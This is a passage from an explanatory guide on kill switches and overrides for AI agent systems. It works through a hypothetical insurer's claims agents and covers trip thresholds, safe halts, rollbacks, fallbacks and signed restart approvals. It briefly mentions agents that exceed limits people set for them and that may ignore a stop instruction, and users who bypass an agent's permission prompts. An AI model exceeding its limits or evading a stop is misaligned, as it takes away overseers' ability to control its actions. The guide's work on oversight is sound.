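The accounts from OpenAI and Microsoft are useful, but both companies were describing their own tools, and neither measured how the number of bypasses rises with the share of false alarms. The insurer therefore can't take a tolerable false-alarm rate from them. It would have to record its own bypasses and check afterwards how many trips were real.

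### Waiting for confirmation

The cost rule compares stopping now with carrying on until complaints arrive. The insurer can also wait a day for more evidence. If the drift is real, waiting leads to 100 wrong payments at $200 each, or $20,000, which happens to equal the cost of a stop. If the drift is harmless, waiting may avoid an unnecessary stop. Even if the next day's evidence showed for certain whether the drift was real, waiting would cost p × $20,000 on average and save (1 − p) × $20,000. Waiting can therefore save money on average only when p is below 50%.

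The simplest way to wait is to require the same result on several days. Suppose the insurer keeps the earlier daily test, in which five or more wrong payments among 400 graded claims make a bad day. A model with an error rate of 1.5% has a bad day about 72% of the time. The insurer could use this in several ways:

| Trip rule | Average time between false trips | Average delay in detecting a rise to 1.5% |
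|---|---|---|
| One bad day | 19 days | 1.4 days |
| Two bad days in a row | 13 months | 3.3 days |
| Three bad days in a row | 20 years | 6.1 days |
| One bad day, confirmed by a second sample of 400 on the same day | 1 year | 1.9 days |
| CUSUM with a threshold of 6.1 | 1 year | 2.1 days |

With one update a month and 1 in 20 unsafe, the insurer would get about 0.6 unsafe updates a year. If the override tripped after a single bad day, only about 3% of trips would be correct, far too few to justify stopping. Waiting for a second bad day raises that to about 39%, but when the drift is real, wrong payments continue for almost two more days. Waiting for three bad days in a row would take so long that, on average, complaints would reveal the problem first.

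Taking a second sample on the same day works better than waiting for the next one. It cuts false trips almost as much and adds only about half a day to the average delay. The insurer would grade another 400 claims about 19 times a year, which is only 5% more grading. This assumes staff can grade them the same day.

CUSUM also works better than requiring two bad days in a row, because it takes account of how bad each day was. A confirmation period treats five wrong payments the same as 50, so even a disastrous update would run for two days. The insurer can avoid this delay by adding a rule that triggers the override immediately if a day's sample contains ten or more wrong payments. The approved model would produce that many only about once in 60 years.

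Gandalf has two layers for a similar reason. The fast layer analyzes only faults within an hour of a release and produces a decision in about five minutes. The slower layer covers 30 days of data, takes about three hours, and can stop a release that the fast layer has approved. In one case, machines began crashing between 24 and 72 hours after an update, too late for the fast layer to detect.

OpenAI's coding agent also combines two confirmation rules. In the version OpenAI describes, the program interrupts a task if Auto-review denies three requests in a row, or ten of the last 50. Any other outcome resets the count of consecutive denials. An agent that repeatedly received two denials and then an approval would never reach three in a row, but the ten-denial rule would stop it at the fourteenth request.

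### Separate levels for tripping and clearing

An override that trips and clears at the same level can switch back and forth. Suppose the insurer sets both thresholds at a 1.5% error rate and checks a sample of 2,800 claims each week. A model with a true error rate of 1.5% would measure below the threshold in about half of the weeks, so the insurer might restart it one week and stop it again the next, at $20,000 a time.

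Engineers usually prevent this by setting the alarm to clear at a level well below the one that trips it. If the insurer trips at 1.5% and clears only below 1.0%, the same model would clear by chance in about one week in 100. The gap doesn't delay the trip, but it does delay the return of a repaired model, because the insurer first needs a week of results from a trial run. Grading more claims per day would shorten the trial.

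### Graded responses

A milder response than a full stop can make sense at a lower probability. Suppose the insurer can hold only the larger payments for staff to approve. This costs $5,000 and prevents half of the $100,000 loss, so it pays once p exceeds 5,000/50,000, or 10%. Going from there to a full stop costs another $15,000 and prevents the other $50,000, which pays only above 30%. With the milder option available, the threshold for a full stop rises from 20% to 30%:

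| Probability that the drift is unsafe | Cheapest response |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | Keep paying |
| 10% to 30% | Hold the larger payments |
| Above 30% | Stop all payments |

This helps when unsafe updates are rare. If only 1 in 100 updates is unsafe, p is 16% after the single check trips. That is too low for a full stop but high enough to hold the larger payments while staff grade another sample. Holding only those payments adds no delay before the insurer acts, but if the drift is real, half of the harm continues, at a cost of $10,000 a day compared with a full stop.

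OpenAI also varies the severity of its response to suspected cyber misuse. Depending on the case, it may warn a user, restrict the account's access to advanced cyber capabilities, or suspend or ban the account. Rerouting to GPT-5.2 is milder than a ban because the user can continue working if the weaker model is good enough for the task.

Narrowing the scope of a response also reduces the harm from a false alarm. OpenAI's rerouting began with checks on whole accounts, so one mistake could affect all of a user's work, and the company planned to move to checks on individual requests in most cases. For API customers, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes temporary suspensions of up to seven days, which a successful appeal can end sooner. If the customer's software gives each of its users a separate identifier, OpenAI can suspend a single user after a human review and warnings. Otherwise,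 it may suspend the whole organisation.

The insurer could similarly stop only Spanish claims if the errors were confined to them. Only about 40 of the 400 claims graded each day would be in Spanish, so gathering the same number of graded claims would take ten times as long unless staff graded more Spanish ones.

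## Choosing between halting, rerouting and rolling back

Once tripped, the override can halt the system, reroute its claims or roll back the update. The wrong choice can do more damage than the drift. A halt leaves urgent claims unpaid, rerouting may send claims to a fallback that makes more errors than the model it replaces, and a rollback can restore software that no longer works with the systems around it. The insurer should decide beforehand which to use, because it won't have time to think this through during an incident.

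### Four questions

The answers to four questions settle most cases:

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Can staff undo the next action? | Go on to the other questions | Block the action at once |
| Is delay itself dangerous? | Find another way to handle the urgent cases | Halt, and investigate |
| Is there a tested fallback with enough capacity? | Reroute | Send urgent cases to people and hold the rest |
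| Is the model change known to be the cause? | Roll back, after testing the old configuration | Stay halted or rerouted until someone finds the cause |

The override should block outgoing documents as soon as it trips, before anyone has looked at the other questions, because staff can't undo the disclosure of a medical report to a stranger, whereas they can usually reverse a payment.

Delay can be anything from harmless to disastrous, depending on the system. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes an override for a pendulum that a motor keeps balanced upside down. If the controller simply stopped, the pendulum would fall. Most insurance claims can wait a day, but a family whose house has flooded needs money for a hotel that night.

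Rerouting claims to an untested fallback model means making another unapproved model change in a hurry. Rolling back helps only if the update caused the errors, which the insurer can check by running the old and new versions on the same claims.

The insurer will often use all three actions in turn. It can halt payments within seconds, reroute urgent claims within the hour, and roll back once the comparison has shown that the update caused the drift.

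### How to halt safely

A safe halt has four steps:

1. Refuse new work. The intake program puts new claims in a queue and tells policyholders to expect a delay.
2. Block every action with an effect outside the system, such as payments, emails and changes to other companies' records.
3. Settle the half-finished steps. For each one, find out what has already happened, then complete it, cancel it or compensate for it.
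4. Save the state of every claim, along with the agents' messages, the tool calls and the model versions, before anyone restarts or repairs anything.

The block has to work from outside the agents, because a faulty agent may not obey an instruction to stop. Suspending a payment agent's access to the bank, for example, works whether or not the agent obeys. If operators only kill the agent's process, connected services may keep carrying out its earlier instructions. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises that emergency controls may need to restrict network access and cut the links between agents and the infrastructure that runs their models, according to an opinion article in Gulf News. The agency published this interim advice on August 20, 2026, and formal guidance will eventually replace it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

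Some work can safely continue during a halt. *Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows* has a useful test for this, although its purpose is to decide which steps may start early on a guess. A step qualifies if it meets at least one of three conditions:

- It has no outside effect, like reading a document.
- Doing it twice leaves the same result as doing it once, like setting a claim's status to "under review".
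- Its effect stays behind a barrier until a check has passed, like a letter in a drafts folder.

The reading agent could therefore finish its current documents, which would give engineers more examples of the fault. An ordinary payment meets none of the three conditions.

If the insurer's 10,000 daily claims arrive evenly around the clock, about seven start each minute. If each takes six minutes, about 42 will be in progress when the override trips. Most will still be with the reading or policy-checking agent, so the insurer can discard the work and restart from the original documents, but the few that have reached the payment agent need more care.

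### A payment that was sent but not recorded

Suppose the payment agent instructs the bank to pay 1,400 for a damaged fence. The bank pays, but the override cuts the connection before the confirmation arrives. The insurer's database still lists the claim as unpaid.

A lost connection looks the same to the insurer whether or not the bank received the payment instruction. If the insurer sends the payment again, the policyholder may receive 2,800, but if it assumes that the bank has paid, the policyholder may receive nothing. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) makes the general point that an error message alone does not prove that a web request had no effect.

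The usual solution is to give each payment a permanent reference. Ordinary software creates the reference from the claim number and saves it before the first attempt. After the halt, staff look up that reference at the bank:

- If the payment is complete, they record it and check the amount.
- If it is pending, they let a correct payment go through and cancel a wrong one.
- If the bank has no record of it, they wait until a delayed instruction could no longer arrive. Then they check the amount and send the payment again with the same reference.

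If the bank rejects duplicate references, staff can safely resend a correct payment without waiting. If it doesn't, the insurer can't use its own log as a substitute. The log records what the insurer sent, but only the bank can check for a duplicate and make the payment in a single step. The insurer should ask the bank before an incident whether it rejects duplicate references. It should also design the block to stop new payment instructions but let confirmations and status queries through.

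### Why restoring an agent's history does not undo its actions

Many agent frameworks save checkpoints, which are copies of an agent's messages and progress. In the fence claim, restoring the last checkpoint from before the fault and letting the agent continue could cause a second payment. The restored agent would have no record of the first payment, and restoring the checkpoint would not reverse it.

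A language model also makes duplicates harder to catch. *ACRFence* (2026) explains that when a model repeats a step, it may word the request differently or invent a new reference number, and the bank will then treat the request as a new payment. Ordinary software should therefore create the reference number. The paper lists problems with repeated or irreversible actions in 12 agent frameworks. A maintainer of LangGraph, one of them, confirmed that resuming can repeat actions and called this difficult to fix. Google warns in the documentation for its own framework that rewinding an agent can't undo outside effects.

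El Hamraoui and colleagues base their recovery method on this distinction. When an agent loses track of its task, their software searches backwards through the agent's steps for writes, which are actions that changed something outside the agent. If it finds only reads, it restores an earlier point in the message history and the agent tries again. If it finds a write, it calls a person. The researchers plan for later versions to reverse some writes automatically. Even a fault that involves only reads can return if its cause remains, such as a misleading document still in the mailbox. Restoring the insurer's reading agent would likewise achieve little while the altered model was still running it.

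### Compensating for completed steps

When the insurer can't undo an action, it may be able to compensate for it. *From Proposal to Verified Effect* (2026) describes sagas, which Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed in 1987. A saga splits a long task into small steps and gives each one a compensating step. If the task fails partway, the software runs the compensating steps for the steps already completed. If the system paid a claim of 1,400 as 14,000, the compensating step would be to recover 12,600. This doesn't restore the earlier state, because the policyholder may have spent the money.

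The insurer should write the list of compensating steps in advance and leave its agents out of the repair. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises an earlier system, SagaLLM, for using a language model to choose each compensating step and fill in its details, which adds another chance of error. The risk is greater after a trip, because the model doing the repairs might be the one that caused the damage. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found only 27 with any rollback mechanism. It recommends linking every outside action to the records that justified it. Staff could then find every payment that relied on a document the reading agent had misread.

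Some actions have no compensating step. *Atomix* (2026) tested several ways to stop a cancelled task from sending emails, with 100 trials for each of five reasons for cancellation, such as a timeout or a late veto. Sagas let emails out under four of the five, because an email can't be unsent. Restoring a checkpoint and trying again let them out under two. The paper's own tool, also called Atomix, holds every irreversible action until the task has passed its checks, and it let none out. Two older methods also let none out, but they needed more code for each new tool. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled some actions, 60% of the emails were sent, so holding works only if irreversible actions are labelled correctly.

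The insurer could hold payments in the same way. Its cumulative sum test takes 2.1 days to detect the altered model, which makes about 315 wrong payments in that time. If every payment were held for a day, about 150 of those would still be in the queue when the test detected the problem. But every policyholder would wait an extra day all year to guard against an unsafe update that happens less than once a year. It makes more sense to hold only the largest payments.

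### Where to send the claims

The insurer has four kinds of fallback to choose from:

| Fallback | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An older model from the same supplier | A fault in the latest version | The supplier may retire it |
| Another supplier's model | A fault that affects everything the first supplier serves | It needs its own prompts, tests and baseline |
| Fixed rules | Simple claims | They can't handle the rest |
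| People | Urgent or unusual claims | Too few of them |

Changing the model usually calls for changing the prompts. The insurer has spent months adjusting its instructions to one model, and another may follow them differently. The output format may differ too, as Chishti and colleagues found even among Claude models. The insurer should therefore keep a separate set of prompts for each fallback model and approve the model and prompts together, as it would approve an update.

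If a claim is already in progress, the fallback should start again from the policyholder's documents, because the altered model's notes may contain the error that tripped the override. To avoid repeating actions that the system has already taken, such as payments and letters, the fallback also needs a list of them drawn from the logs rather than from the agent's own account.

Rerouting to people is the option most limited by capacity. Suppose the insurer can assign 50 staff, who each process six claims an hour. In an eight-hour day they handle 2,400 of the 10,000 claims that arrive, and the other 7,600 wait. After three days the backlog is 22,800 claims. If the restarted system can process 12,000 a day, only 2,000 more than arrive, it will need over eleven days to catch up. Wrong payments will also pile up if the same staff normally reverse them. But 50 people could easily handle the urgent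 claims, perhaps 500 a day, while the rest wait. Capacity can also limit rerouting to a second supplier's model, because that supplier may cap the number of requests and the first supplier's other customers may switch to it at the same time.

The fallback may also share the fault, because identical copies fail in identical ways. *GURU* (2026), a paper on designing agents for safety-critical engineering, cites operating experience from digital control systems in the nuclear industry, where software faults common to every copy are the main concern when several systems fail together. The established defence is to use different designs. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) adds that duplicates offer little protection against design faults in systems that learn. For the insurer, even a different model helps only if the fault lies in the original model. If the policy database contains the wrong coverage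 limits, every model that uses it will approve the wrong payments.

An older version of the model is the easiest fallback to set up, because the insurer already has prompts and a baseline for it. But it is available only as long as the supplier keeps serving it. The insurer should record each fallback's retirement date and prepare a replacement before then.

### A simple program behind a complex one

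Engineers have long used simple fallbacks to make complex controllers safe. In the Simplex architecture, a complex controller that nobody can fully verify runs the system in normal operation, a simple verified controller stands by, and a monitor switches between them. According to Nesti and colleagues, Simplex was originally designed for safely testing new controllers and updating running systems, which is similar to the insurer's problem.

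Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with a sorting program. Suppose we have a fast program that we can't verify and a slow one that we can:

1. The fast program may rearrange the items in a list, but a small verified program prevents it from adding, deleting or changing any.
2. When it finishes, the verified program checks that the items are in order, which is much easier than sorting them.
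3. If the order is wrong, or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list.

The result is always correct, whatever the fast program does. It would be correct even if a person did the fast sorting.

An aircraft's computer often can't verify that a steering command is correct, but it can still allow the command if a simpler backup controller would be able to recover from the result. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose normal controller is highly sophisticated. Its backup uses control laws from the 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the backup can handle.

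The monitor has to switch before the aircraft leaves that range. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to time the switch, which is to leave a margin for the furthest the system could move before the next check.

The insurer can do the same calculation with wrong payments. Suppose the bank can recall a payment for up to five days. Staff reverse 150 a day, so they can clear a backlog of up to 750 in time, provided that the fallback adds almost none. If the worst plausible update makes 300 wrong payments a day, the backlog grows by 150 a day. With daily checks, the insurer should switch once the backlog reaches 600. If an update could make 1,000 wrong payments a day, the backlog could grow by 850 between checks, which is more than the whole allowance. The insurer would then have to check more often. (It can only estimate the backlog from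 graded claims, so it should add something to the margin.)

Sha says designers must verify that faults in the complex part can't corrupt the simple one, that the simple part runs in time, and that it works correctly despite the expected faults. The insurer could easily violate the first condition. If its fixed rules take the amount from the reading agent, and the agent has misread 1,400 as 14,000, the rules will approve 14,000. The rules need to take the amount from a source the agent can't alter, such as a form the policyholder filled in.

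*GURU* applies Simplex to language-model agents, using a rules engine to choose between the agents' proposals and those of validated engineering programs. Programs can check many engineering answers, which helps. In *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) describe adapting such methods to language-based controllers as an open question. No equation defines a correct insurance decision. The insurer's rules can guarantee that a payment goes to the policyholder, stays under a ceiling and doesn't exceed the amount claimed, but they can't guarantee that the damage happened.

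### Amazon's case against fallbacks

Amazon almost never uses fallbacks in its own services, for reasons the Amazon engineer Jacob Gabrielson gives in *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*. Engineers find it hard to recreate the conditions in which a fallback runs, so it may contain faults that stay hidden for years, until it first runs in an emergency. A fallback is also worse than the normal method, or the company would already be using it, so an emergency is a bad time to switch to it.

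In about 2001, a fallback caused an outage at Amazon. The company had started to display shipping speeds for every product, and each web server cached recent answers to reduce the load on the main database. If the cache failed, the server queried the database directly. This worked for months. Then all the caches failed at around the same time, every server queried the database at once, and the database locked up. The whole website went down, and Amazon's warehouses worldwide stopped too because they used the same database. Without the fallback, customers would only have been unable to see shipping speeds.

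The insurer's fixed rules are worse than the approved model because they send more claims to staff, but they may still be much better than an altered model that makes wrong payments. This answers Gabrielson's question about switching to something worse, but the objections about hidden faults and sudden load still apply.

Gabrielson recommends using both methods in production all the time, for example by choosing between their answers at random. He calls this failover, not fallback, because the second method is then part of normal operation. The insurer could send 1% of its claims, or 100 a day, to the fallback. If the fallback gets 0.8% of them wrong, compared with 0.5% for the approved model, that adds an average of 0.3 wrong payments a day. At $200 each, they would cost about $22,000 a year, roughly the cost of one stop.

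Sending a hundred claims a day through the fallback would reveal broken prompts and retired versions, but not a lack of capacity. Amazon's fallback worked until every server needed it at once. To test capacity, the insurer would occasionally have to send the full load through the fallback for at least an hour.

Gabrielson also recommends letting whoever made the request handle the failure, for example by trying again later. For claims that can wait, this amounts to a halt, which avoids most of the risks of a fallback.

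### What triggers automatic rerouting today

Many companies reach language models through a gateway, which is software that passes requests to several models and can switch between them. GitHub's coding assistant rerouted requests on July 20, 2026, when a supplier began to return errors for GPT-5.3-Codex. According to GitHub's *Disruption with GPT 5.3 Codex* (2026), the company began investigating at 16:03 UTC and reported at 16:39 that it was rerouting requests automatically. At 17:21 some users could still expect failed responses, and GitHub advised them to choose another model. The incident ended at 18:37.

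The trigger here was a failed request, which a program can easily recognise. A request that produces a wrong payment still succeeds at the network level. The blog post *Your AI Feature Needs a Kill Switch That Isn't a Deploy* notes that such a response arrives with the normal success code, at the normal speed and in a readable format. One incident can't show what triggers other gateways, and OpenAI reroutes requests for a different reason, suspected cyber misuse. But a gateway that checks only for errors won't react to harmful drift, so the insurer would have to connect its own trip rule to the switch.

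A gateway's switch to another model is itself a model change, so the insurer should compare the replacement's outputs with the baseline.

### How a rollback can make things worse

Rolling back may not be the safest choice, even though the old configuration worked before, because some of the programs, data and instructions it worked with may have changed since.

Suppose an update makes the reading agent write amounts in cents, and engineers adjust the payment agent to divide by 100. If the override restores only the old reading agent, which writes amounts in dollars, a claim for $1,400 leads to a payment of $14. The insurer has to restore both agents together. It also has to reprocess any unpaid claim that the new reading agent has read, or the old payment agent will treat 140,000 cents as $140,000.

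The trading firm Knight Capital made its situation worse in a similar way in 2012. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, sets out what happened:

1. Knight had stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003, but left its code on the servers that sent orders to the stock market.
2. In 2005 engineers moved the counter that told Power Peg when an order was complete. They didn't test Power Peg again.
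3. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused Power Peg's old activation signal for a different purpose. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked.
4. On August 1 customers' orders arrived with the signal. Seven servers handled them correctly. On the eighth, the signal activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer had a working counter.
5. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven correct servers. The old code was still there, and the same signal now activated it on those servers too.

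In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades. Knight Capital lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute of the incident.

The rollback failed because the meaning of the activation signal had changed. The old code had been harmless only while nobody sent that signal. A test on one server, disconnected from the market and using that morning's orders, would probably have exposed the problem. Before rolling back, the insurer should likewise run the old configuration on recent claims with payments blocked.

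Knight also had no procedure for halting the servers when they behaved abnormally, although it had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups. An internal system sent staff 97 emails about a Power Peg error before the market opened, but the emails were not designed as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. The SEC concluded that technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. According to the SEC (2013), Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings and agreed to pay $12 million.

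Knight was running ordinary software, which stays the same until someone changes it. But after a silent update to a hosted model, the insurer may have no earlier version to roll back to, and would have to stay halted or use a fallback.

### How much to stop

The insurer can cut one link, stop one agent or shut down the whole system:

| What stops | What keeps running | When it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
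| The link from the payment agent to the bank | All three agents | As a first step, while staff look for the fault | Medical reports can still leak by email |
| The reading agent | The other two, until they run out of claims | When tests have traced the fault to that agent | The other agents still hold figures that it misread |
| The whole system | Nothing | When the cause is unknown, or after a leak | Urgent claims stop too |

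Cutting the link to the bank prevents wrong payments while the agents keep producing evidence. However, the approved payments that pile up are not safe to release, and the insurer has to process them again if the reading agent was at fault.

*Cost-Aware Speculative Execution* includes a table that matches each kind of warning to a scope. The responses limit how freely later steps may start on a guess:

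| Warning | Scope | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The success rate of guesses over 100 trials falls more than 20% below that of the previous 500 | One link | Guess more cautiously for an hour |
| Too many bad results pass the check | One link | Stop guessing and alert an engineer |
| Spending exceeds the monthly limit | Every link | Guess as cautiously as possible until the next billing cycle |
| An agent gets a new model version | Every link that uses the model | Only trial runs for 24 hours |

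This is one engineer's proposal for saving time and money, tested only on synthetic numbers. A false alarm there slows the system a little, so it can respond automatically to fairly weak evidence. A full stop costs the insurer $20,000, so it should not copy the proposal's thresholds.

The last row does contain a useful idea for the insurer, setting the scope by model as well as by agent. If the reading and payment agents run on the same model, an update that has visibly affected one may have affected the other in ways nobody has measured yet, so the insurer should treat both as suspect.

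When nobody knows where the fault is, it is usually better to stop too much at first and narrow the stop later. Knight could have ended its problem by disconnecting only the eighth server, but its staff didn't know that. Disconnecting all eight would have interrupted customers' trading for a while but cost far less than searching for the fault while the servers kept sending orders.

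## Deciding who may stop and restart the system

Knight Capital had no procedure for when staff should disconnect a faulty server. To avoid the same problem, the insurer should decide in advance who may stop its claims system and who may restart it. The system should be easy to stop but hard to restart, because a mistaken stop costs $20,000, while a mistaken restart reintroduces a known fault. A restart can usually wait for a proper check.

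### Who may stop it

The insurer can let the override stop the system alone, give a person a short time to cancel the stop, or leave the decision to a person. If the altered model makes 100 additional wrong payments a day, the arrangements compare like this:

| Who decides | Time from alarm to stop | Additional wrong payments meanwhile | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The override alone | Seconds | Almost none | Every false alarm causes a full stop |
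| The override, unless a person cancels within 30 minutes | 30 minutes | About 2 | The person may cancel a real alarm |
| A person | About 15 hours on average | About 63 | Nights and weekends |

The last row assumes that staff work from 9 to 5 on weekdays and act as soon as they see the alarm. An alarm at 5 p.m. on a Friday would go unanswered for 64 hours, long enough for about 267 more wrong payments.

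OpenAI has a rule like the one in the second row. Its policy is to pause the activity concerned in its most severe monitoring alerts unless responders establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, according to Gulf News. The pause therefore goes ahead if nobody answers the page.

Letting a person cancel alarms saves money only if that person can tell false alarms from real ones. The single check described earlier trips 38 times in 400 updates, and half of those alarms are false. If a reviewer cancels half of the false ones, the insurer saves about $190,000. But each cancelled real alarm costs $80,000 more than a stop would have, so cancelling one in eight of them eliminates the saving. The half-hour delay adds only about $8,000 across all 19 real alarms.

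The insurer can avoid even that delay by holding payments while the reviewer decides. About 208 claims arrive in half an hour, and few policyholders would notice such a short wait. The reviewer then releases the payments or confirms the full stop. If the reviewer doesn't respond, the full stop takes effect automatically.

This arrangement suits wrong payments, because staff can reverse most of them and the harm builds up over hours. A confirmed leak of a medical report should trigger an override that nobody can cancel. Where stopping is dangerous, as with the balanced pendulum, the override should switch to a tested fallback and leave any further action to a person. Crossing a warning level, such as 1.0% wrong payments, only starts an investigation, so a person can decide the next step.

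Anyone on duty should also be able to stop the system by hand without a manager's permission, because a clerk who answers the phone may hear of a problem before there is enough evidence to trigger the override.

The model's supplier can stop it too. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* asks whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer should shut down AI that is part of a company's business software. In the insurer's case, the supplier can withdraw the model from every customer, but only the insurer can cut its payment agent's link to the bank. If the supplier then announces a fix, the insurer still has to test it before payments resume.

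### Why the override runs outside the agents

An override shouldn't depend on the payment agent's cooperation. If the insurer relied on a prompt instruction to stop when errors become more common, the updated model would have to detect the change in its own behavior. An update that makes a model misread 1,400 as 14,000 could also make it misread its error count or ignore the instruction, without any intent to evade it. In tests, agents have also exceeded limits that people set for them.

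In practice, independence means several things:

- The override runs as a separate program, with its own login.
- It reads outcomes from records that the agents can't change, such as the bank's list of payments.
- The agents can't edit its thresholds, baseline or log.
- It can cut the payment agent's access to the bank directly, without going through the orchestrator, which may itself run on a language model.

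The override can also fail, and a crashed override looks much like one that has found nothing wrong. Jim Sherlock of the cybersecurity company ProCircular recommends in IT Brew that agents use credentials with a time limit. The insurer could give its payment agent a bank credential that lasts ten minutes and allow only the override to renew it. If the override went down, payments would stop within ten minutes even if the agent was working properly, so the insurer might want to run a spare copy of the override.

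The people who approve a restart also need some independence. *RADE* warned that operators gain from loose limits, and a claims manager whose bonus depends on fast payments has a similar reason to want the system restarted. The insurer could require approval from someone in its risk department. The engineer who made the repair should not be the one to approve the restart.

### Restarting in stages

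Once staff have settled any half-finished payments, the insurer can return the system to service in five steps.

**Step 1.** To find the cause, engineers run the approved and altered versions on the same claims. If the two perform equally well, the override was probably a false alarm and the insurer can skip to step 3. If the altered version is worse and nobody knows why, it stays out of service.

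**2. Test the repair with payments blocked.** The repaired system processes past claims for which staff have already worked out the correct payment. These should include the claims that caused the trip, but most should be ones the engineers didn't use to design the repair. Someone who rewrites a prompt around 24 failed claims can easily make those 24 succeed without fixing the general problem.

The betting test can show when the results are good enough to clear the override. This time the bettor bets that the error rate is below the 1.0% clearing level. Wealth is multiplied by 0.995/0.990 = 1.00505 after a correct payment and by 0.005/0.010 = 0.5 after a wrong one. If the true rate is still 1.0% or higher, the chance that wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. If the repair has brought the rate back to 0.5%, the bettor needs about 1,900 claims on average to reach 20. Staff grade 400 claims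 a day, so the insurer collects that many in five days and can replay them within hours.

**3. Admitting a small share of live claims.** The insurer could start with 400 claims a day, or 4%, which is few enough for staff to check each one before payment. The fallback handles the rest. Software should pick the claims at random, because a trial on easy claims would show little about how the system handles harder ones. Live claims can reveal problems that a replay can't, such as a broken connection to the bank.

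**4. Widening the share.** The insurer might move to 25% of claims and then to all of them, with the cumulative sum test running throughout. The test normally starts from zero, but a system that has just tripped deserves more suspicion. Starting the score at half the threshold of 6.1 cuts the time to detect a return to 1.5% from about 2.1 days to 1.3, but adds roughly a 3% chance of a false trip soon after the restart.

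**5. Record who approved.** The record should name the person who approved each increase and list the test results that they saw.

### Signed decisions to restart

*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, by Marcelo Fernandez, contains a detailed design for such a record. Recovery software may clear a halt only if the halt is transient, meaning the drift subsides within a set window. After a persistent halt, a named person must decide whether to resume once within a stated scope, refuse, or recalibrate by changing the baseline.

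The record of that decision has two parts. Software fills in the evidence, which includes the drift estimate, the time, the cause of the halt, a unique event number, and hashes of the baseline and the agent's log. (A hash is a short code that changes if the original does.) The person adds their name, decision, reasons and scope, then signs both parts with a private digital key. The software doesn't have this key, so the running system can't forge an approval, and the approver can't later deny having signed. Changing either part after signing makes the signature invalid.

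In Fernandez's main test, a simulated system halted 3,812 times. Recovery software cleared 2,012 of the halts, and the other 1,800 all ended with a valid signed record. But a coded rule made all 1,800 decisions, and under the default settings it resumed the system every time. With stricter settings it resumed 1,037 times, refused 727 times and recalibrated 36 times. No halt bypassed the procedure, but the test can't show whether real people would make good decisions.

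The software that checks the digitally signed records rejected all 1,800 attempts to alter, forge or reuse one. In another test, Fernandez submitted the same approval 1,000 times within its five-minute validity period. The software accepted all 1,000 when it didn't check the event number, and only one when it did. Fernandez also describes a version that needs signatures from two people, so one stolen key isn't enough. The paper acknowledges that a valid signature proves which key approved the restart but doesn't show whether the approval was wise.

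The paper's single author is affiliated with a company called TraslaIA, and the results would be more convincing if someone independent had repeated the tests. The drift it studies also differs from the insurer's, because it builds up within one long run of an agent. Five of six open models crossed the drift threshold after roughly 150 to 260 steps, and the sixth didn't cross it in 500. Fernandez suggests setting the window to at most half the number of steps a model takes to cross the threshold, so that the halt comes first. But under the paper's own definition, the window opens only once drift has reached the threshold.

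The insurer should be wary of automatic recovery. The effect of a model update doesn't wear off, so the cause of most real trips would persist. Intermittent faults, like Anthropic's routing error in 2025, are the exceptions, but recovery software might restart the system during a quiet hour while the fault was still there. It would be safer to allow automatic restarts only after technical interruptions that the insurer's logs can confirm, such as a lost data feed.

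### Why the system must not renew its own baseline

If the insurer's system recorded the altered model's 1.5% error rate as its new baseline, measured drift would fall to zero, but the 100 extra wrong payments a day would continue.

A rolling baseline can come to include a higher error rate without anyone deciding to accept it. Suppose the baseline is the average error rate over the previous 30 days, and the override trips when the current rate is at least 0.8 percentage points higher. An update raises the rate from 0.5% to 1.5%, a gap of 1.0 point, and the override trips. A manager thinks the alarm is false and keeps the system running. Each day at the higher rate raises the average. After a week the average is above 0.7%, so the gap is below 0.8 points and the alarm clears. After 30 days the average is 1.5% and the gap is zero.

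A baseline sometimes needs to change after a trip, for example because the update was an improvement. In that case, staff should grade the claims on which the versions differ, and someone outside the team should approve the new baseline. Fernandez's design similarly requires a signed decision to recalibrate before the baseline can change.

### Emergency bypasses

During a halt, someone will have a good reason to bypass it. For example, a family whose house has flooded needs money for a hotel, and the queue for staff may be long. The safest bypass is for a person to work out the payment from the family's documents and send it manually. Reconnecting the payment agent only for urgent claims is much riskier, because it sends those claims back through the suspect model.

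Risky bypasses easily become routine because they usually work. At an error rate of 1.5%, a manager who reconnects the agent for 20 urgent claims has a 74% chance of seeing no wrong payment, and may reasonably feel that the halt was excessive. The next bypass is then easier to justify. Eventually somebody makes it permanent, much as some of OpenAI's own users did to stop their coding agent from asking for permission.

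The insurer can make this less likely by limiting each bypass:

- It covers a named list of claims and expires after a few hours.
- A second person has to approve it.
- It has its own event number, so nobody can use the same approval twice.
- Someone outside the team reviews it the next working day.

Frequent bypasses usually mean that something else needs repair, such as an override that trips falsely too often or a fallback that is too slow for urgent claims. The insurer should also check how often approvers refuse. A real log with 1,800 approvals and no refusals, like the one from Fernandez's default test, would suggest that the approvers had stopped reading the evidence.

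### What laws and official guidance require

Most official texts focus on the ability to stop an AI system and give much less guidance on when to stop it or how to restart it.

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) has the most detailed binding rules, which apply to systems it classes as high-risk:

- **Article 14** requires a design that lets human overseers disregard or reverse the system's output, and bring it to a safe halt with a "stop" button or similar procedure.
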